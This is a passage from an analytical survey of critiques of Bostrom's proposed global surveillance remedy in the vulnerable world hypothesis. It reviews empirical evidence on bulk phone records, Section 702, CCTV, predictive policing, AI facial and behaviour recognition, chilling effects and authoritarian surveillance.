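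The story better supports a slightly different worry, that insiders could betray a surveillance state. Ye can betray humanity because the state has put her in charge of a powerful transmitter. A surveillance state would need many engineers and officers with access to its systems, and the greatest danger would come from any it had turned against itself.

### States as the larger danger

Most objections to the Panopticon appeal to privacy or freedom, which Bostrom can accept and weigh against his own considerations. Tabarrok leaves those values aside and argues that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. His objection is more damaging because, if he is right, the vulnerable world hypothesis gives no reason to build such a state.

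Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, and one critic applies this argument to states. On this view, a state whose task is to prevent catastrophe forever must also stay in power forever, whatever its rulers are like. It would therefore crush dissent and might look for scapegoats. It would also have reason to suppress any technology that shifted power away from it, even a harmless one. The result could be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom himself counts as an existential catastrophe.

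Tabarrok also doubts that a world state would stick to its task. Governments already have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies, but almost all of them keep paying because the small groups that benefit care more about the subsidies than the public does. A world state would be open to the same pressures. He adds that it would want better weapons than anyone else had, so it might search for black balls while stopping others from developing the antidotes.

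Tabarrok has some support, since some of the worst disasters in history happened when governments killed or starved their own people. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which government policy largely caused, killed perhaps 30 million people, or about 1 percent of the world's population. That is a fifteenth of Bostrom's threshold, and Tabarrok acknowledges that no such event has reached it. He guesses that at least 15 percent of people would strongly resist a global surveillance state, and that killing them could be a catastrophe in itself, but he has no data for the guess.

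His comparison with farm subsidies also has a weakness. Rulers lose little when they waste public money, but an engineered pandemic could kill them and their families, so even a selfish government would have a strong motive to stop one. This argument doesn't apply to dangers that rulers could survive, such as a famine or a weapon only they controlled.

Readers of his essay replied that the world might need unusual powers only for a dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom doesn't offer one. That seems right, and Sanchez makes a similar point about systems that are hard to dismantle.

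Tabarrok also objects that an AI that watched everyone on Earth and could call out armed police would itself be a catastrophic risk. In Bostrom's description, the software only classifies what it sees, and a human officer decides whether to act. That is much less dangerous than an AI agent that could send police itself. But with millions of alarms a day, officers might get used to approving whatever the software suggested.

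### A system in good hands

Some critics think the surveillance system would do harm even if honest people ran it. One online critic tests this idea by assuming, in Bostrom's favor, that the system is effective, global, democratically approved and run by good people.

The main remaining harm is that surveillance discourages independent thought. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy while they are forming new beliefs, because new ideas often offend the majority and need time to develop before anyone else sees them. He thinks surveillance inclines people toward "the mainstream and the boring". Richards was writing about ordinary surveillance by states and companies, but his argument applies much more strongly to a camera worn around the neck. Bostrom similarly says that people who are always on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". This could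 also make a society worse at noticing its mistakes, including mistakes about which technologies are dangerous.

Surveillance could strengthen or weaken trust. Bostrom thinks less crime would make people more willing to deal with strangers, which would lead to new kinds of business and social life. The online critic answers that trust has value partly because people choose whom to give it to, so it would no longer mean much if cameras guaranteed everyone's good behavior.

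A government that trusted the surveillance system might also become complacent and stop paying for vaccines and stockpiles. One reader compared this worry to the claim that seat belts make people drive recklessly, and pointed out that attackers might overestimate the system too and give up. The point about attackers lends little support to Bostrom's argument, because fear of capture does not deter the people in his "apocalyptic residual".

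The critic's assumptions are also unlikely to all be true at once. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should destroy a city, but voters in many countries might still refuse to wear a camera, because each person would give up a great deal of privacy for a small reduction in their own risk. If some countries refused, attackers could go there, and if someone imposed the system on those countries, it would no longer be democratic.

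### Whether Bostrom recommends it

People who discuss Bostrom's article often disagree about whether it advocates mass surveillance. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize the study of existential risk for relying on the values of a small, unrepresentative group, and call for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. They cite the vulnerable world hypothesis as an example, describing it as an argument that extreme surveillance and policing are needed. They warn that an authoritarian state might co-opt these measures, and they see little evidence that such draconian policies are necessary or effective. Defenders of Bostrom replied that he makes a conditional claim and says openly that he doesn't know whether the condition is true.

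The article contains passages that support each side.

| Where Bostrom says it | What he says |
|---|---|
| Opening summary of policy implications | A general ability to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction "would need" real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some scenarios before anyone invents the weapon |
| Discussion of timing | Governments that wait until they can see the danger may have no time to build the system |
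| Discussion of good and bad effects | The article "offers no judgment" about the overall balance |
| Conclusion | The hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, and whether this would be desirable overall remains unsettled |
| Practical advice | It may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as better tracking of materials and equipment in biotechnology |

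These statements are consistent. The summary describes what full protection would require, and a person can agree with it and still decide that such protection isn't worth it. Bostrom argues that the hypothesis is a reason to view stronger surveillance more favorably, but he does not recommend building the Panopticon. Cremer and Kemp are wrong if they mean that he wants governments to adopt the system now, but they are right that he offers no evidence that it would work.

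The summary is also stronger than the argument behind it. A society that prepared good enough defenses, such as the antidotes Tabarrok describes, might turn a black ball into a gray one without watching anybody. Surveillance is necessary only if people want protection against every easily made weapon, including those that no defense could stop.

Bostrom's critics have a better case about presentation. He published in a policy journal and put the sentence about worldwide surveillance near the top. The essay in *Aeon* closes by telling readers who can influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilize civilization. The journal article closes in much the same way, but after pages of qualifications. Bostrom gives the possible harms of surveillance only a few sentences. Some readers thought he should have either presented the work purely as philosophy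 or discussed the history of totalitarian surveillance at length.

Press reports show how easily the qualifications got lost. Futurism reported on Bostrom's talk at the 2019 TED conference in Vancouver and told its readers that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". It called the idea radically dystopian. Yet the same report quotes him as saying that surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", and that he is only pointing out that they might be the only way to survive a black ball. (It also has him saying that this would be so "if we are lucky", where he presumably said or meant "unlucky".)

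The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) presented Bostrom's four possible ways to stabilize the world as a single program that people would have to carry out in full, from stopping Google to setting up a one-world government. Bostrom had offered them as separate possibilities. The article did say that he wasn't endorsing the hypothesis as correct, but a reader who remembered only the alarming part would come away with the wrong idea.

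### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen shares the critics' horror of the Panopticon, citing the Stasi (East Germany's secret police) and the Soviet Gulag. He says people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, and he suspects there are other solutions. But he thinks it is worth seriously asking whether anyone could design a surveillance system that increased liberty.

He begins with his surprise that Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done individuals relatively little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. He doesn't deny that abuses happen, and he doesn't offer these organizations as models. He wants to know why they seem to do so much less harm than the Stasi did, and whether careful design could prevent the harm they still do.

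His proposal, "provably beneficial surveillance", would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He proposes it as an alternative to research on provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if the people who build the most powerful systems want them to be safe. Good surveillance could also stop builders who don't care about safety.

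Nielsen finds it encouraging that past surveillance has been so badly designed. Agencies have usually worked with little outside oversight and without effective competition, and they have rarely split the work among organizations with different motives. Since few designers have tried to put the public first, he expects easy improvements. He mentions the messaging app Signal as an example of a design that does put the public first.

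Signal is an awkward example because its operators can't read its users' messages, while a system that looks for plotters has to be able to see some of what people do. Nielsen also says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes it hard to see how competition could prevent abuses. And part of the reason Apple does less harm than the Stasi is surely that Apple can't arrest anyone, whereas the Panopticon would combine Apple's knowledge with the powers of the police.

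A proof could show that a program reveals a recording only when five of seven keyholders agree, or that it deletes all other recordings after a day, but not that the keyholders would judge well or that the police would behave properly once they had the recording.

Mutual surveillance might address some problems that proofs can't. Nielsen refers in a note to *The Transparent Society* (1998), in which the writer David Brin argues that cameras are bound to spread, so citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that this ignores differences in power, since a driver who can look up a police officer's record is still the one who may go to jail. Mutual surveillance would make abuses easier to discover, but it would protect people only if courts or voters could then punish the officials responsible.

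## Empirical studies of surveillance

The dispute over the High-tech Panopticon depends partly on whether surveillance can stop nearly every attacker, as Bostrom's remedy requires, and whether it would damage free societies, as his critics expect. Nobody has built a system like the one he describes, so the evidence comes from systems that watched fewer people or recorded much less about them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

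If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, software that detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people each year will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people imprisoned for every plotter is ten times stricter. To meet it, if every alarm led to prison, the software could wrongly flag at most about 0.01 percent of people a year.

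| False alarms per year | Innocent people flagged | Per plotter, with 8,000 plotters | Per plotter, with 80 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 80 million | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 800,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 percent | 8,000 | 1 | 100 |

The rarer plotters are, the worse the ratio gets, so a smaller apocalyptic residual makes the world safer but makes surveillance less accurate.

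Human review would reduce false alarms. If the Panopticon's officers cleared nine in ten of the innocent people flagged, software with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would meet Bostrom's ratio. But if they also wrongly cleared 1 percent of the flagged plotters, the number who escaped would rise from 80 to about 159. Officers might do worse, because they would be judging the same footage that misled the software.

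A low yearly rate of false alarms also requires a much lower hourly rate. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day produces 5,840 hours of footage a year. To wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of people a year, the software could make one mistake in about 58 million hours of footage.

### Phone records and targeted interception

The closest American precedent for watching a whole population is a National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013.

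Analysts started from a phone number that officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone phoned 100 different people, a three-step search from one suspect would reach about a million numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the program with access to classified documents. Its chairman told Congress that the board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and knew of none in which it helped to discover a hidden plot (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

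Those findings are good evidence that the records added little to ordinary detective work. They are weaker evidence about the Panopticon, because phone records can't show what someone is building, and there may have been few hidden plots to find.

In 2015 Congress replaced the program with a narrower one, limited to suspects and their contacts. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The new program led to only 15 intelligence reports, and PCLOB found that just two of them told the FBI anything new. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer 2020), the FBI in response vetted one person, taking no further action, and opened one investigation into a phone number that the authorities already knew about.

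Targeted interception seems to have been much more useful. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year, according to Michigan Public (2026). In PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the board's staff credit the program with helping to capture terrorists and avert threats to life. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information from the program.

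That percentage measures how much officials use the program, not what they would have missed without it, and outsiders can't check most of the cases. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) also points out that the board had only one sitting member when the staff published the report, too few to approve it. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), although a court's annual authorization let collection continue.

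A 2016 British review was more favourable to bulk collection. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four powers to collect data in bulk. Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016) says he found a proven operational case for three and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth, bulk hacking of equipment. *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website, adds that he considered whether other methods could have been as effective. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, objected that the timetable was rushed and that he had shown the powers to be useful, not necessary. Even a necessary power might miss many attackers, while the Panopticon would have to catch almost all of them.

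### Whether safeguards hold

The American programs also provide evidence about abuse. Medine said the board had seen no sign of deliberate misuse of the phone records, only mistakes caused by the program's size and complexity. This fits Nielsen's impression that modern agencies have done individuals relatively little harm, though a worse government would have been tempted to exploit five years of intact records.

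After years of improper FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that the number of searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025 and that nearly all now follow the rules. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the FBI had also been running searches through a "filtering" tool that nobody counted or audited. The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024 and reported that it was switched off in early 2025, so the 2024 totals are unreliable. Searches about politically sensitive subjects, such as journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

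The staff also report that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment may be discouraging agents from making searches they ought to make. Bostrom's structured transparency would face the same trade-off, because each layer of permission that restrains officials also gives them a reason not to pursue a doubtful case.

### Cameras and predictive policing

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 40 years of research on closed-circuit television (CCTV) in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*. The studies compared crime in places that got cameras with crime in similar places that did not. On average, crime fell by about 13 percent relative to the comparison areas, and by more than a third in car parks. The cameras had no clear effect on violent crime. They worked better when someone actively watched the screens and when the authorities combined them with other measures. The research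 organization 3ie rates its confidence in the review as low.

Cameras probably prevent car theft mainly by making thieves think they will get caught. This effect is little help against the apocalyptic residual, whom punishment does not deter.

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as professional analysts did. Patrols that followed its forecasts in Los Angeles cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sold the software. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a RAND trial found no significant effect on property crime.

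Chicago's police took on a problem closer to Bostrom's when they made a list of 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared these people with similar people not on the list. Those on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. The police seem to have used the list to find suspects after shootings rather than to prevent shootings.

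Even common crimes are hard to forecast precisely. Sankin and Mattu (2023), journalists at The Markup, checked 23,631 predictions that one company made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and time. Burglaries happen every week and provide plenty of data, but a new weapon of mass destruction would have no past cases to learn from.

### What AI can recognize now

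AI has become very good at recognizing faces. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. By the force's count, 10 of the system's 2,077 alerts were false, so about 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned set off a false alert. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were Black. At that error rate, if everyone walked past such a camera once a day, about 0.12 percent of people would face a false alert each year, more than ten times the rate that Bostrom's ratio allows.

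Matching a face to a list of wanted people is much easier than recognizing a plot, and it misses plotters whom nobody suspects because they are not on the list.

Software that interprets behavior has done worse. France tested it on public cameras around the 2024 Paris Olympics, looking for a fixed set of events such as abandoned bags, fires and people entering closed areas. The official evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that the results were very uneven. The software was fairly good at spotting people in forbidden areas, but on the national railway it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62 percent were false and only 21 were useful. The early stages of an unfamiliar weapon are harder to recognize than an abandoned bag.

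Automated checks of private messages produce many false alarms. Technology companies scan for images of child sexual abuse and report them to an American clearinghouse, which passes some on to other countries. German federal police received about 206,000 such reports in 2024, and nearly half did not involve a crime under German law.

Speech is the newest target of surveillance. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Securus, which provides phone services to American prisons, had trained AI models on years of inmates' calls and was testing them to find signs of planned crimes. The company does not seem to have published error rates.

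Large language models could help police look for unfamiliar weapons, because they can work from a written description where older software needed thousands of examples. Police could therefore start looking for a newly discovered danger within hours, as Bostrom's scenario of sudden discovery requires. Nobody seems to have measured how many plots such a model would miss.

Cost is no longer a fundamental obstacle. At Google's 2025 prices for its cheapest Gemini 2.5 model, analyzing 16 hours a day of sound and low-resolution video, sampled at one frame a second, would cost roughly $340 per person per year, compared with Bostrom's figure of $140 for the whole system. Prices have been falling fast, and a small program in the tag could discard most of the footage before analysis, but Bostrom's tag would record much more than one frame a second from a single camera.

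Detecting a danger does not guarantee preventing it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated checks and human reviewers flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. The company closed the account but judged that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have prevented the killings, but the company would also have reported many people who only wrote about violence.

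### From ordinary crime to every attempt

The weak results for phone records and street cameras don't prove that the Panopticon would fail, because a thief can avoid a street camera by going elsewhere but would wear the Panopticon's tag everywhere. Intelligence agencies have also often lacked the staff to use the information they already have. In 2017 Britain's MI5 had about 3,000 active suspects in its terrorism investigations and another 20,000 people it had previously investigated. Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena that May, was one of the 20,000. A public inquiry later found that MI5 had missed a significant chance to act on intelligence about him. Software that reviewed every file every day might have flagged him.

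Closer surveillance also has limits. Prisons control people far more tightly than any free society does, yet inmates in American state prisons kill more than 100 people in a typical recent year. Prisons don't watch everyone continuously, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the last few attacks are the hardest to prevent.

Success is also hard to verify. Police could test the Panopticon by sending actors to imitate plotters. By the usual rule of thumb, if it caught all 300 of 300 actors, they could be fairly confident that it missed no more than 1 percent of similar plots. A pathogen that could devastate the world in one release might require a miss rate of at most one in 820,000, and confirming that would take about 2.5 million tests without a miss. Real attackers would also try methods that the testers had not thought of.

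Existing studies support the modest claim that monitoring helps solve and prevent some crimes, especially when officials already know whom or what to look for. They neither confirm nor refute Bostrom's more optimistic view of what surveillance could do against Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### Reading and speech after the Snowden disclosures

Medine told Congress that bulk collection could be expected to chill free speech and association, but the board did not measure this. Researchers used the disclosures of June 2013 as a natural experiment. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as Al-Qaeda and car bombs. Visits dropped abruptly after June 2013, by between 20 and 30 percent. Visits to articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

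Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few percent.

Both studies show people avoiding lawful reading because someone might be watching. But news coverage of terrorism also rises and falls for other reasons, which comparison articles can't fully control for. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch 2015) found that public interest in privacy soon faded and few people changed how they used the internet. The chilling effect may therefore have been real but brief, at least for people who had little reason to fear the government.

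Surveillance may affect what people say more than what they read. In a survey of more than 500 American writers late in 2013, PEN America, a writers' organization, found that 16 percent had avoided writing or speaking about some subject because of surveillance. The writers chose to answer a survey from a group that campaigns on the issue, so the true figure may be lower. In an experiment for *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of the 255 participants that the government monitors the internet. Those who thought the monitoring was justified became less willing to give an opinion when they believed most people disagreed with them. This supports Bostrom's concern that people who are always on the record might become blandly conventional, though the participants only reported what they would be willing to do.

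All of these people knew that the government was probably not looking at them individually. Someone wearing a camera would have much more reason to be careful, but no study shows how much larger the effect would be. The effect might also shrink as people got used to wearing one.

### Surveillance under authoritarian governments

The evidence on repression is stronger. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compares Chinese counties before and after they received new digital surveillance systems. Counties that got the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a government that knows who its opponents are can arrest them and has less need to keep everyone else content.

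*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest later. This is some of the best evidence that AI surveillance can control a population, so it supports both Bostrom's claim that such systems work and his critics' fear of how rulers would use them. However, a protest is much easier to detect than one person acting in secret, because crowds gather in public and take time to form.

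Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, found that the Syrian government's killings were more targeted in areas with better internet access and more indiscriminate where access was poor. Better information may therefore reduce bystander deaths while making it more dangerous to oppose the government.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighboring East German counties in which the Stasi had recruited different numbers of informers. Decades after the state collapsed, people in counties with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed. The findings on trust matter to Bostrom's case because he suggests that better social control could increase trust.

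The Stasi's informers were often friends and colleagues of the people they reported on, which gave people a direct reason to distrust those around them. Cameras might not have that effect. All four studies also concern governments that already wanted to suppress opposition, so they don't show whether surveillance would turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.

### What monitoring people accept

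Support for surveillance depends heavily on the target. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 82 percent of Americans accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists' communications, but only 40 percent accepted monitoring of American citizens in general. The second figure is more relevant to the Panopticon, which has to watch everyone to find people whom nobody suspects yet.

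Public acceptance of surveillance also depends on its purpose. In a 2019 Pew survey, 59 percent of Americans accepted police use of facial recognition to assess threats in public places, while 15 percent accepted its use by advertisers to study reactions to their displays. In a 2023 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, 14 percent of respondents favored government cameras in every home to reduce domestic violence and other crimes. Support was 29 percent among people under 30.

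Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between Security and Convenience*, found that 67 percent of people surveyed in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 38 percent in Germany. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize the government, and others may not have known how the government uses the technology. Support for China's social credit system, which rates people's conduct, fell among Chinese students when Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told them it could be used for repression.

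None of these surveys asked about a world in which anyone could destroy a city. The closest test of Bostrom's prediction about public support is the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Shortly afterward, 55 percent of Americans told Pew that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011 that had fallen to 40 percent. The loss of several cities would frighten people far more, so support might last longer, but if the vulnerability were permanent, people would have to keep accepting the tags through long periods without an attack.
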